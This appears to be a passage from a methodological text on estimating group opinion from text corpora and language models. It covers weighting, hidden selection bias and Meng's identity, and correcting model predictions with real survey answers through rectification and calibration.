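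### Using members' own words

The remaining approach is to give the model something that members wrote or chose. Chen also studied where people prefer subtitles to break into two lines. Profiles of a viewer's age, language and hearing did not help the models predict that viewer's choices. Showing the models ten of the viewer's own choices did help, and worked just as well without the profile. The models were then right about as often as a simple predictor using the same ten choices, so the benefit came from the data and not from the models' knowledge of people.

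*GroupEnvoy* (2026) describes a chatbot that speaks for absent members of another group in a discussion. Each of these people wrote about 200 Chinese characters about themselves and their relevant experience. When a question goes beyond this material, the chatbot states that it is inferring an answer from their backgrounds. Unlike a normal persona prompt, this separates members' words from the model's guesses. However, the chatbot can speak only for the people who contributed, not for everyone like them.

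A developer could apply the idea on a larger scale by training a model on a corpus written by members of a group. This removes the outsiders, but it doesn't make the writers typical of the group. DOCKET includes about 7.7 million comments from individuals and only about 5,500 from unions, and a union's comment presumably reflects the views of its officials and lawyers more than those of an average worker. Members' memoirs, blogs and forum posts come from people who wanted to write about belonging to the group.

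In the example, dropping the 40 documents by outsiders lowers the estimate from 92% to 80%, which is still 10 points too high. This is because the 10 members who mention their group favour the policy more than the other 40 members, 27 of whom support it. The corpus also contains documents by those 40, but a search for the group's name won't find these documents. Any members who wrote nothing are missing from both figures.

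## Selection that no recorded attribute explains

Weighting could move an estimate further from the truth than the raw one, even if a developer knew every author's true group and weighted the groups perfectly. This can happen when there is unobserved selection, meaning that among people with the same recorded attributes, the chance of being in the sample depends on the thing being measured. Survey researchers call this non-ignorable nonresponse.

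So far, the weights for groups A and B have relied on B's 50 documents resembling 50 drawn at random from everyone in B. Suppose instead that only 20% of B ever write about the policy, and that the 50 documents come from them. As before, 70% of B's writers support the policy, but only 40% of its non-writers do. Support in B as a whole is then 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40%, or 46%. A's writers are still typical of A, where support is 30%, so true support in the target population is 38%.

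The raw corpus gives 32%, which is 6 points too low. The weighted corpus gives 50%, which is 12 points too high, so the correction doubles the error.

### When weighting makes things worse

The raw corpus contains two errors that partly cancel. B has too little weight, which lowers the estimate by 18 points, and B's writers support the policy more than the rest of B, which raises it by 12. Weighting corrects only the first error, so the weighted estimate is 12 points too high.

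Weighting always helps if the error it removes and the hidden error have the same sign. If they have opposite signs, it helps only when the error it removes is more than twice as large as the hidden one. The table shows how the result depends on the opinions of B's non-writers.

| Support among B's non-writers | True support in B | True support overall | Error of the raw 32% | Error of the weighted 50% |
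|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 30% | +2 | +20 |
| 40% | 46% | 38% | −6 | +12 |
| 47.5% | 52% | 41% | −9 | +9 |
| 70% | 70% | 50% | −18 | 0 |
| 90% | 86% | 58% | −26 | −8 |

The corpus is the same 1,000 documents in every row, so analyzing them cannot show which row is true. A model trained with group labels would estimate a 40-point gap between A and B in every row, but the true gap in the second row is 16 points.

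Opposite errors are plausible for text. A group that writes little may be represented mostly by its most committed members, like the people in B who mention their group when they discuss the policy.

### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of a sample average, whatever process selected the sample. Suppose the target population has N people and the sample includes n of them. Let R be 1 for the people in the sample and 0 for everyone else, and let Y be 1 for supporters and 0 for opponents. The sample average is the population average of R × Y divided by the population average of R, which is n/N. Subtracting the true average of Y gives

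error = [average of R × Y − (average of R) × (average of Y)] / (n/N).

The part in square brackets is the covariance of R and Y, which equals their correlation ρ multiplied by their two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √((n/N) × (1 − n/N)). After cancelling, this leaves

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the answer Y. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It measures how strongly being in the sample goes together with giving a particular answer. The formula is pure algebra and assumes nothing about how people got into the sample.

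In the example, each group has 5,000 members, so N is 10,000, n is 1,000 and the square root is 3. The corpus includes 8.4% of the population's supporters and 11.0% of its opponents, which makes ρ about −0.041. Multiplying −0.041 by 3 and by a σ of 0.485 gives the error of −6 points.

A correlation of 0.041 sounds negligible, but even much smaller ones matter in large populations. Meng's main case is the 2016 American presidential election. He guessed that all the polls of the last few weeks together might have reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. To find a realistic ρ, he compared the answers in a large election survey with the actual vote in each state, and got about −0.005 for supporting Donald Trump. If half of all voters back Trump, this means that about 0.95% of his supporters answer the polls, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. The error is then

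−0.005 × √99 × 0.5 = −0.025,

or 2.5 points. This is the typical error of a random sample of 400 people, so the 2.3 million answers are worth about 400 random ones. The usual margin of error for 2.3 million answers would be 0.06 points. Meng deliberately used unweighted answers to measure ρ, and says that weighting could improve the results considerably, so 400 is not an estimate of what a carefully weighted pool of polls is worth.

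Random sampling avoids this problem because it keeps ρ around 1/√N, or 0.00007 for 231 million voters. When people select themselves, nothing forces ρ to shrink as the population grows. Meng calculates that with a ρ of 0.05, even a dataset covering half of all eligible voters would be worth no more than 400 random answers.

The formula also covers weighted samples if ρ is the correlation between the answer and each person's weight (zero for people outside the sample) and Kish's effective sample size replaces n. Weighting the example changes ρ from −0.041 to +0.034, which is slightly closer to zero. But the effective sample size is 190, so the square root rises from 3 to 7.2 and the error doubles.

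Kish's figure is therefore a poor guide here. As *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out, it reflects how much the weights vary but not the selection bias that remains after weighting. A random sample of about 65 people would have the same error as the raw corpus, and one of about 16 would have the same error as the weighted corpus.

### N and n for a text corpus

For a question about opinion, N is the number of people in the target population and n is the number whose opinion on it appears in the corpus. Most documents don't mention a given policy, so n is far smaller than the number of authors and usually a tiny share of N. The formula then reduces to comparing the rates at which supporters and opponents publish their opinion. If supporters are 1.5 times as likely as opponents to do so, an evenly split population will look 60% in favour, however large the corpus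 is.

The analogy with a survey is imperfect in several ways. For example, Meng's (2022) lecture slides, *Building Representative Miniatures out of Non-representative Big Data*, list the assumption that everyone in the sample belongs to the target population. But a web corpus also contains text by foreigners, companies, bots and people who have died, and a developer can't always recognise such text.

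Authors also differ in how much they write. The weighted formula covers this case if each author's weight is the number of documents they wrote, but these weights serve no useful purpose and reduce the effective sample size.

The formula also assumes that people's recorded answers are their real ones, which is doubtful for social media, where people report exaggerating or softening their views. It describes the average of a sample, while a language model's answer is a prediction that also depends on the prompt and any post-training. The formula can therefore describe the error a perfect predictor would inherit from its corpus, but not the whole error of a chatbot.

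### Large surveys that stayed wrong after weighting

Researchers rarely know the true figure for a whole population, but they had one for vaccination in the United States in 2021 because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared that count with three of the surveys that asked people whether they had received a dose.

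| | Responses | Share of invited people who answered | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | about 1% | +17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 6–8% | +14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | about 50% | +4.2 points |

All three estimates were weighted. The Facebook survey weighted mainly by age, gender and state, and left out education and race. People with no more than a high school education made up 21% of its weighted sample, compared with 39% of American adults. They were less likely to be vaccinated, so weighting by education as well would have removed part of the error.

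The Household Pulse survey had better weights, which matched the population on age, sex, state, education and race, but its vaccination estimate was still more than ten points too high. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political party and rural residence contributed, but the survey didn't weight by either, and census agencies are not allowed to ask about party. In *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates of COVID-19 Vaccine*, Andridge (2023) suggests a more direct mechanism, that people who oppose vaccines are less willing to answer a survey about the pandemic. In that case, selection depends on the answer itself.

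By April, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses were only as informative as a random sample of fewer than 10. The official count could also be wrong, but Bradley and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis assuming it was off by 5% or 10%.

They also tested how much of the small survey's success came from its weights. When they weighted Axios-Ipsos with only the Facebook survey's variables, age and gender, its error in one March wave grew by about 1 point, to 2 points, while the Facebook survey was off by 11. Most of the advantage therefore came from recruitment. Ipsos invites people by post and gives tablets and internet access to those who have none. But small surveys aren't always accurate, and two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys also missed the official figure. The problem also occurs in Germany, where *Evaluating the accuracy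 of survey data* found that 29 of 34 surveys differed significantly from the official vaccination rate for adults under 60, with a median error of 9.8 points.

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the Facebook survey, object to this verdict in *Big data, big problems*. They agree that the survey overestimated vaccination, but say they designed it to detect trends and local outbreaks, which a biased survey can do if its bias stays constant. By early May its ranking of the states agreed well with the official one. Even in late March, when agreement was poor, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as well. They also point out that ρ covers only selection, while some of the error may come from people misreporting their vaccination status.

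*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) supports both sides. The Indian version of the Facebook survey was off by 37 points on average, and its 25,000 weekly responses were about as accurate as 2 random ones. In America, the median error was 12.8 points for the vaccination rate but only 0.7 points for its weekly change. The survey also estimated the gap between men and women far more accurately than the overall rate. But an error of 0.7 points in the same direction every week adds up to about 10 points over 14 weeks, which is roughly how much the survey's error grew that spring.

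A corpus might similarly be better at tracking changes in opinion than at measuring its level, as long as the same sort of people keep writing. We can't count on that. Törnberg found a 50-point swing among people who post on Twitter/X, and a model trained on posts from there would show a large shift in public opinion that mostly didn't happen.

### Weighting by guessed attributes

The surveys asked people for their age and education, but social media posts rarely come with this information, so researchers have to estimate it. Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, tested whether weights based on such estimates are useful. They collected 1.6 billion tweets from 6 million users in 2,041 American counties and estimated each user's age, gender, income and education from the words they used. They then weighted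 the users to match each county's census figures and used the weighted language to predict the county's deaths from heart disease, suicides, life satisfaction and share of people in poor health.

Without weights, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.640 with the true values. Weighting by age lowered this to 0.487 and weighting by income lowered it to 0.599. Weighting by gender made no difference, and weighting by education raised it slightly to 0.648. Weighting by all four at once gave 0.627 or 0.541, depending on the method.

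Giorgi and colleagues trace the losses to two causes. Models that estimate age tend to shrink their estimates towards the average of their training data. The models therefore classified too few users as old, and those few received very large weights. Some counties also had only about 100 users, so splitting them into 11 age bands left many bands nearly empty. Gender and education had only two categories each, which is probably why weighting by them did no harm.

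They fixed the first problem by stretching the guesses to match a national survey of Twitter users. For the second, they merged neighbouring bands until each had at least 50 users and added a few imaginary users in census proportions. With these changes, weighting by income raised the average correlation to 0.677, and the explained variation in life satisfaction rose by about half. They chose the settings based on accuracy on the same four statistics, so the gains may be somewhat overstated. Weighting by age still did no better than no weighting, even with merged bands.

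These failures come from noisy attributes and small cells, and they add to the errors from hidden selection. Selection may depend on a person's real age, while the weights can use only a guessed age. In the original version of the example, where the truth is 50%, suppose a classifier guesses the group correctly for 90% of the documents from each group. It labels 140 documents as B, of which 95 are really from A. Support among those 140 is 43%, and the weighted estimate is 36.5%, so weighting with this fairly good classifier corrects only a quarter of the 18-point error.

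In *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data*, Wang, Hale and colleagues (2019) inferred the age and gender of Twitter users from their names, biographies and profile pictures in 32 languages, and estimated how likely each kind of person was to be on Twitter. This clearly improved their population estimates for regions across Europe. However, they were estimating how many people live in each region, not what those people think, so the study measured no opinion that hidden selection could depend on.

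### Attributes that predict the answer

Weighting is still worthwhile. Meng, who is not optimistic about it, says that it often reduces the error. In the vaccine surveys, the underrepresented groups were less vaccinated, and the people missing within each group probably were too. Both problems made the estimates too high, so weighting corrected part of the error.

Weighting works best when the recorded attributes predict the answer well, because people in the same group then mostly agree and hidden selection distorts the group's estimate less. In the example, supporters in B are 2.7 times as likely to write as opponents, so 70% of B's writers support the policy, compared with 46% of B as a whole. If 95% of B supported it, the same ratio would put support among B's writers at 98%, an error of 3 points instead of 24.

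This effect appears in the identity as a smaller σ within each group. It helps explain why pollsters are keen to weight by party, since most supporters of a party vote the same way. A corpus rarely records anything that predicts opinions as well as party does. People who share a language, website and date are still divided on most questions, and adding more attributes makes overlap harder to achieve.

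### How strong hidden selection would have to be

Although the documents can't show how B's non-writers differ from its writers, an analyst can work out how different they would have to be to overturn a conclusion. This is called sensitivity analysis. If x is the share of B's non-writers who support the policy, true support in the target population is

22% + 0.4 × x.

With no assumption about x, true support could be anywhere from 22% to 62%. The claim that at least 40% support the policy is false if x is below 45%. At x = 45%, supporters in B would be 2.3 times as likely to write as opponents. People can then argue about whether a ratio of 2.3 is plausible, which is more useful than a general warning that the corpus may be biased. The calculation also requires the share of B who write, which has to come from outside the corpus, for example from a survey that asks people whether they post.

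With many attributes, a single number like x is not enough. *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (2022) uses two. One measures how far the weights are from what they would be if they included the missing attribute, and the other measures how strongly that error correlates with the answer. If the sample records the attribute but nobody knows how common it is in the target population, the analyst only has to try different population shares and recompute the weights. This could suit text quite well, because a developer can often see how frequently an author posts but may not know how many people in the population post that often.

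Andridge's method uses the recorded attributes to judge how bad the hidden selection might be. It combines them into a single score that predicts the answer, and measures how far respondents' scores are from the population's. A parameter φ then sets how much selection depends on the answer itself. At φ = 0 it depends only on the score, and at φ = 1 only on the person's underlying tendency to give that answer. For people who didn't respond, the method shifts the average tendency by the gap in scores multiplied by

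[φ + (1 − φ) × r] / [φ × r + (1 − φ)],

where r is the correlation between the score and that tendency. If r is 0.9, the multiplier runs from 0.9 to 1.1 as φ goes from 0 to 1, so hidden selection can't change much. If r is 0.2, it runs from 0.2 to 5, and the data say very little. Andridge applied the method to the Facebook and Household Pulse surveys, and found that it would have revealed the direction of their bias and given useful limits on its size.

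However, the multiplier is always positive, so the method assumes that hidden selection shifts the estimate in the same direction as the selection we can see. That was true of the vaccine surveys but not of groups A and B, where the range would start near 50% and go up, leaving out the true 38%.

An analyst can measure hidden selection, rather than assume a value for it, only with a known answer from outside the sample. Meng explains that a sample contains no direct information about its own ρ, because everyone in it has R = 1. But analysts can calculate ρ for some questions by comparing the sample with election results, vaccination records or census figures. Meng suggests using values from earlier elections as a plausible range for the next one. A developer could do the same with a corpus by comparing the votes its authors report with the official results, then assuming similar values of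 ρ for questions without known answers.

The risk is that ρ can differ greatly between questions and change over time. In the survey that gave −0.005 for Trump's supporters, the average for Hillary Clinton's was close to zero. Bradley and colleagues found that ρ rose during the spring of 2021 in both large vaccine surveys, and noted that this could happen even if each person's willingness to respond stayed the same. Early on, eligibility rules mostly determined who was vaccinated. Later, people chose for themselves, and their choices may have been more closely related to their willingness to answer a survey.

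A known answer to a closely related question can also help correct the estimate. Yang and colleagues adjusted the Facebook survey's estimate of vaccine hesitancy using the official vaccination rate and the relationship between vaccination and hesitancy in the Axios-Ipsos survey. The median error fell from 13 points to 1, but part of that improvement was guaranteed because their benchmark for hesitancy came from the same Axios-Ipsos data. If no known figure is closely related to the question, someone has to ask members of the population, including people who don't write.

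## Correcting predictions with answers from the real population

In the example where most of group B never writes about the policy, the weighted corpus gives 50% support, but the true figure is 38%. If a pollster picks 400 people at random from the whole population and all of them answer, about 152 (38%) will support the policy, with a standard error of about 2.4 points. The silent members of B are as likely as anyone else to be picked for the poll, but no weighting of documents can add them to the corpus.

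The same 400 answers can also correct a model. If the model predicts an answer for each of these people, the pollster can compare the predictions with their actual answers. The difference includes every source of error, whether from the mix of documents, self-censorship or post-training, and the pollster doesn't need to know how much each contributed.

### Measuring the error

This method goes by the names rectification and prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, assume that an analyst knows the attributes X of a large number of people, N, and has answers Y from a much smaller number, n. A model turns each person's attributes into a prediction f(X). The estimate of the population average is

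(1/N) Σ f(X) + (1/n) Σ [Y − f(X)],

where the first sum runs over the many people without answers and the second over the few with them. The first part is the average prediction. The second is the average of the human answer minus the prediction, which corrects the first.

Suppose the model gives every member of A a 30% chance of supporting the policy and every member of B a 70% chance. According to the census, the groups are equally large, so the average prediction for the population is 50%. By chance, the pollster's 400 people include 220 from A, of whom 66 support the policy, and 180 from B, of whom 83 do. Support among the 400 is therefore 37.25%, while the average prediction for them is 48%. The model's average is 10.75 points too high for these people, so the corrected estimate for the population is 50 − 10.75, or 39.25%.

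The correction works however bad the model is, because over many random samples the average prediction for the sample equals the average prediction for the population, so the two cancel and only the true average is left. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) notes that survey statisticians had this formula in the 1970s and called it the difference estimator. Language models can now supply the predictions for almost any question.

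### How much weight to give the model

In this sample, the 400 answers alone gave 37.25%, which is closer to the true 38% than the corrected estimate. This is partly luck, but the model's predictions also made the estimate worse. They put the groups 40 points apart, when the real gap is 16, so the correction overcompensated for the 20 extra people from A.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with this by giving the model's part a tuning weight λ:

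human average + λ × (average prediction for the population − average prediction for the sample).

At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human answers, and at λ = 1 it uses the original formula. When N is large, the best λ is the covariance of answers and predictions divided by the variance of the predictions. Here that equals the real gap divided by the predicted gap, 16/40 = 0.4. The estimate becomes 37.25 + 0.4 × 2, or 38.05%.

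| | Estimate from this sample | Typical chance error | Worth how many human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers only (λ = 0) | 37.25% | 2.43 points | 400 |
| Full correction (λ = 1) | 39.25% | 2.47 points | 387 |
| Tuned correction (λ = 0.4) | 38.05% | 2.39 points | 411 |

So even the best use of this model is worth only 11 extra interviews. In general, the tuned estimate makes n answers worth n / (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between people's answers and the model's predictions for them. Here r is 0.165. With a correlation of 0.5, 400 answers would be worth 533, and with 0.9 they would be worth about 2,100.

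The model helps if it can tell supporters from opponents, even if its average prediction is wrong. If it predicts the same answer for everyone, the two averages in the brackets are equal and the model adds nothing. This is a serious limitation for silicon samples, whose answers are often nearly unanimous.

Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, measured how often this happens in two large American datasets, one of behavioural economics questions and one from a 2024 election survey. The best weight on the model was zero for 26 of 68 questions in the first and 40 of 133 in the second. Tuned rectification cut the average squared error by 3.6% and 1.5%, respectively.

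They gained more by changing how many people answer each question. Their rule makes the number of respondents proportional to the square root of the variance that remains after the correction, and they predict this variance for new questions from earlier surveys. Together with the tuned correction, this cut the squared error by 11.4% and 10.5% compared with a survey that put every question to the same number of people. A pollster can also assign more respondents to the most divisive questions without a model, so part of this gain presumably doesn't come from the model.

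Tuning can also make an estimate worse when there are few answers. The PPI++ paper's claim that its intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data" holds only for large samples. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that with few answers, the error in estimating λ can outweigh the model's contribution. For bell-shaped data, the model helps only if the correlation r exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 answers and 0.10 for 100. The model in the example would need about 39 answers before it helped, although this is only a rough guide for yes/no questions.

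Using the same answers to choose λ and make the estimate also adds a slight bias and tends to make the margin of error look too small. An analyst can avoid this by splitting the answers in half and using each half to choose λ for the other. The correlation must then exceed 1/√(n/2 − 2), so the example would need about 78 answers.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and rectification compared

In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested how rectification combines with different ways of producing the predictions. They used three questions from American surveys. One, from a health survey, asked what people had eaten in the past 24 hours, with the aim of estimating their average calorie intake. The other two, from Pew's panel, asked how people's standard of living compared with their parents' and how well Supreme Court justices keep their political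 views out of their decisions.

They produced predictions in four ways. Two used only prompts, one containing a person's demographic details and the other a persona that a model had written from that person's earlier answers. The other two used fine-tuning, or further training of an already trained model on new data. One model was trained on earlier answers from the same survey, and the other on SubPOP, a collection of 3,229 Pew questions with the real distribution of answers in 22 groups. The correction always used answers from 100 people.

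The errors in the table are percentages of the true average, averaged over the three questions. The last column shows the lowest and highest gain in effective sample size across the questions, compared with using the 100 answers alone.

| Source of predictions | Error, uncorrected | Error, full correction | Error, tuned correction | Gain in effective sample size, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic prompt | 56% | 11% | 4.3% | 2.6% to 6.1% |
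| Persona from earlier answers | 51% | 9% | 5.4% | 1.0% to 14.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the same survey | 35% | 7% | 2.8% | 1.0% to 2.8% |
| Fine-tuning on SubPOP | 86% | 19% | 3.5% | 1.3% to 1.9% |

Without correction, all four did worse than a crude baseline, which had an error of 24%. The baseline used the previous day's answers for the food question and random answers for the other two.

In theory the full correction has no systematic error, so the 7% to 19% that remained is probably mostly chance error, which bad predictions increase. The full correction reduced the effective sample size in every case, by between 14% and 73%. The tuned correction avoided this by giving the model's predictions little weight. The average λ was 0.15 for the food question, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so nearly all the information came from the 100 people. The largest gain, for personas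 on the food question, was equivalent to having 114 people instead of 100, and the gains shrank as the number of human answers grew.

### When one correction makes a group worse

A single correction fixes the overall average but may not fix the groups within it. The model in the example is 12 points too high overall because it is right about A and 24 points too high about B. Subtracting 12 points from both groups gives the correct 38% for the population, but it lowers A from a correct 30% to 18% and B from 70% to 58%, which is still above the true 46%.

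Krsteski and colleagues found the same effect in the food data. They corrected a fine-tuned model with one adjustment for everyone and checked the error in seven groups. It fell in six of them, including men (from 13.9% to 8.7%), but rose for women, from 4.6% to 7.3%.

The solution is to estimate a correction for each group separately, which requires enough answers from every group. With 200 people from each of A and B, the chance error for each is a little over 3 points. A minority that makes up 5% of a sample of 400 has only 20 people, and its chance error is about 11 points. Rectification therefore works worst for groups that are scarce in the corpus if they are also scarce in the population. The pollster can interview extra people from these groups, as long as the analysis then weights each group by its share of the population.

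### Using the answers for training instead

Fine-tuning on survey answers has the advantage of building the correction into the model itself. Training on SubPOP, for example, moves the model's probabilities for the answer options towards the shares of each group that chose them. SubPOP's training answers come from Pew's panel, which is recruited at random, so this comes close to training on a labelled corpus whose authors represent their groups, apart from nonresponse.

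The results depended on how similar the question was to the training data. The model trained on earlier answers from the same survey was only 7% off on the food question, which people had also answered the day before, but it was 34% and 63% off on the two new opinion questions. The SubPOP model had learned to choose between fixed options, so its 181% error on calories is unsurprising, but it was also 45% and 33% off on the opinion questions.

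Krsteski and colleagues also split a budget of 1,000 answers to the food question between fine-tuning and correction. The error was lowest when they used 20% of the answers for fine-tuning. Using a larger share for fine-tuning made the estimates more precise, but also more biased and less predictable.

The same answers can't be used both to train the model and to measure the correction. If a model had memorised the pollster's 400 answers, it would make no mistakes about those 400 people, so the measured correction would be zero and the estimate would stay near the wrong 50%.

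Fine-tuning makes more sense for someone who wants to ask the model many further questions, because rectification corrects one number at a time and doesn't fix the simulated answers.

### Where a correction applies

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) distinguish correcting a model with human answers from using it in place of people because it did well on similar questions. The second approach depends on two demanding conditions.

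The test questions, and others like them, must not have been in the model's training data, or a good result may only reflect memorised answers. Developers of the largest models rarely publish their training data, so researchers can often be sure only about questions written after a model's training data ends. Of 53 studies in an earlier review, only one compared the model with people's predictions on new material.

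The other condition is that the model's errors must be unrelated to whatever the researcher is studying. High accuracy doesn't guarantee this. In one simulation that Hullman and colleagues cite, labels that were 90% accurate gave a regression result that was about 30% off, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

Rectification with human answers to the question itself has looser requirements. The model can have memorised last month's polls, because the new answers still measure its error. But it must not have trained on the new answers, and the people who gave them must come from the same population as the people whose answers the model predicts, or the analyst must be able to weight them to match.

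A correction for one question doesn't automatically carry over to another. The pollster's 12-point error applies to this policy, model, prompt and month. One way to generalise is to list all the questions of interest in advance and put a random selection of them to people. If the pollster picks 40 of 200 questions at random, the average error on those 40 is a fair estimate of the average error on all 200, but it doesn't give the error on any particular question that nobody answered.

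Generalizing from respondents to everyone else is harder, because few surveys get answers from everyone they invite. Suppose supporters of the policy are 1.5 times as likely to respond as opponents, in both groups. The survey will then show about 48% support instead of 38%, and so will the tuned estimate, because rectification passes on the hidden selection in the human sample.

Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, extend the method to surveys with nonresponse. Their estimator starts from the model's predictions for everyone invited and adds the errors among those who responded, each weighted by one over that person's estimated chance of responding. The estimator requires a complete list of the people invited. In their simulations, the bias was small if either the response chances or the predictions were right, though in some cases the 95% confidence intervals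 contained the truth only 88% of the time. When nonresponse depended on the answer itself, the intervals contained the truth at most 0.2% of the time, and they recommend not reporting a corrected estimate in that case.

### Calibrating A/B tests

Companies often use A/B tests, which show two versions of something to randomly chosen users and compare the results. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) ask when a language model could replace the users. They borrow an approach from medicine, where researchers sometimes measure something quick, such as blood pressure, instead of waiting for the outcome they care about, such as heart attacks. Here the quick measure is the model's prediction of how a user will respond.

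The researchers first run some tests with both people and the model. They use the results to learn a calibration function, which gives the average human response for each combination of model prediction and user attributes. They then simulate new tests, apply the function to the predictions and compare the two versions.

This gives the right effect under two assumptions. Surrogacy means that, among users with the same predicted response and attributes, the actual response is independent of which version they saw. This would fail if one version annoyed people in a way that the model's predictions didn't reflect. Comparability means that the relationship between predictions and human responses is the same in the new tests as in the old ones, and that the old tests cover the same range of predictions and attributes (the overlap requirement).

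Persson and colleagues offer a check for each assumption. For surrogacy, they check whether the calibrated predictions have the right average for each version in past experiments that weren't used for calibration. Failing this check refutes the assumption, but passing it doesn't prove that it holds for a new treatment.

For overlap, they measure how far apart the old and new data are for each version, using the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. If no response can be larger than B in absolute value, the error from poor overlap is at most

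2B × (distance for one version + distance for the other).

They tried the method on 417 headline tests from the website Upworthy in which one headline was a question and the other wasn't. Among real readers, questions lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o mini predicted the click rate for each headline ten times, and its average predictions gave a reduction of 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect. After calibration, the reduction was 0.079 points (68% of the real effect) with one flexible machine-learning method and 0.072 points (62%) with another.

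Persson and colleagues say that calibration closes the gap, because the remaining difference is within chance error. But about a third of the effect is still missing from both estimates, and 417 tests are too few to distinguish a full recovery from a partial one.

Random variation in a model's output makes the estimated effect too small, and averaging repeated predictions reduces this bias. If the random variation is as large as the real variation between headlines, a simple calibration recovers half the effect using one prediction and 91% using the average of ten.

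The overlap bound was too loose to be useful when the researchers calibrated on the earliest 80% of the tests and applied the result to the rest. The old and new data had only about 18% in common, and the bound on the error was 3.3, although a difference between two click rates can't exceed 1. The actual error was at most 0.013 percentage points, partly because click rates had changed over time for both kinds of headline and the changes cancelled out. The bound therefore can't be used to distinguish a harmless lack of overlap from a dangerous one. Persson and colleagues conclude that an A/B test on model responses is "correct only by assumption", and that the assumptions are hardest to justify for the new treatments where a model would save the most.

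### What the model adds once people have answered

The pollster in the example didn't need the model. Support is 30% among the 220 people from A and 46.1% among the 180 from B, so weighting the groups equally gives an ordinary poststratified estimate of 38.06%. This is practically the same as the tuned estimate because the model's predictions depend only on the group, which the pollster already knows for everyone.

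A language model that sees only a person's recorded attributes can still help if it combines them in a way that the pollster couldn't learn from a few hundred answers. But statistical models can also combine many attributes, and several studies have compared them with language models.

Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, used a telephone survey of 1,206 people conducted after Taiwan's 2024 elections. They asked three language models to predict each person's answers to 14 questions from the person's demographic details and answers to 28 other questions. Despite the paper's title, all the questions came from the same survey. They compared the models with a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, which they trained on the answers of about 960 respondents and used to predict those of the rest.

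| | Exact answers predicted |
|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 46.6% |
| Simple regression on demographic details | 47.0% |
| Best language model | 52.1% |
| Random forest | 58.3% |

The language models had no individual answers to the 14 questions, but their prompts included the share of the population that gave each answer, which normally comes from a survey. They were about as accurate as the random forest in predicting which party people thought would do most to improve welfare (67% against 66%). On whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, which people rated from 0 to 10, they were right 23% of the time, compared with 56% for the random forest. However, the better two language models preserved more of the variety in people's answers than the random forest did.

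*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) likewise found that four ordinary machine-learning methods predicted individual respondents better than any of four language models. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) scored 37 language models on how well they reproduced survey data. The best scored 0.81, compared with 0.82 for a simple statistical model fitted to other respondents and 0.89 for the same people's own answers.

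Unlike a language model, these methods need answers to the target question from the same population. The language model loses that advantage once a pollster has to collect such answers to correct it. The pollster could instead rectify predictions from a random forest, as long as it was trained on different people from those whose answers are used for the rectification.

So far, the gains from adding a language model to real answers have been small. In the largest case that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human decisions raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. They also ask whether a researcher with enough real answers to measure a model's error reliably would do just as well with those answers alone. The pollster probably would, since the 400 interviews that revealed the 12-point error also measured support to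 within 2.4 points.

According to *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026), which adapts rectification to weighted surveys, even modestly accurate predictions can be useful when they are cheap, real answers are expensive and the analyst knows many people's attributes. Models can also be useful before anyone has answered. *Plausible but Not Valid* considers language models good enough for a pilot study that only needs the direction of an effect, but recommends a simple statistical model for working out how many people to interview. Hullman and colleagues urge caution even for pilots, citing a comparison with 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human studies had found none.

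## Populations that left almost no text

Interviews can correct a model's answers about group B even if B left no documents. Without interviews, an analyst has only the corpus, and the next step depends on why B is missing from it.

### Rare groups and unreachable ones

Some groups are missing only because their text is rare or hard to find, so a larger crawl or a looser filter will collect some of it. If members of B wrote one in every 10,000 documents that a crawler could reach, a corpus of 500,000 should contain about 50 of their documents, as many as in the original example.

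Some people leave no text for a developer to crawl. Four-year-olds don't write documents. Speakers of a language with no writing system can write only in another language, often one they learned at school, and those who can may differ from the rest in age, income and opinions. Researchers can collect new data by recording and transcribing what people in these groups say, but the results depend on whom they choose to record.

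The corpus alone can't show whether a group's text is rare or unreachable. If 1,000 documents drawn at random from everything the crawler can reach include none by group B, then B's share of that text is probably below 0.3%, but it could be 0.2% or zero. If a million documents include none, the limit falls to 0.0003%, but B's share could still be above zero. To tell the two cases apart, the analyst needs outside facts such as literacy rates or who has internet access.

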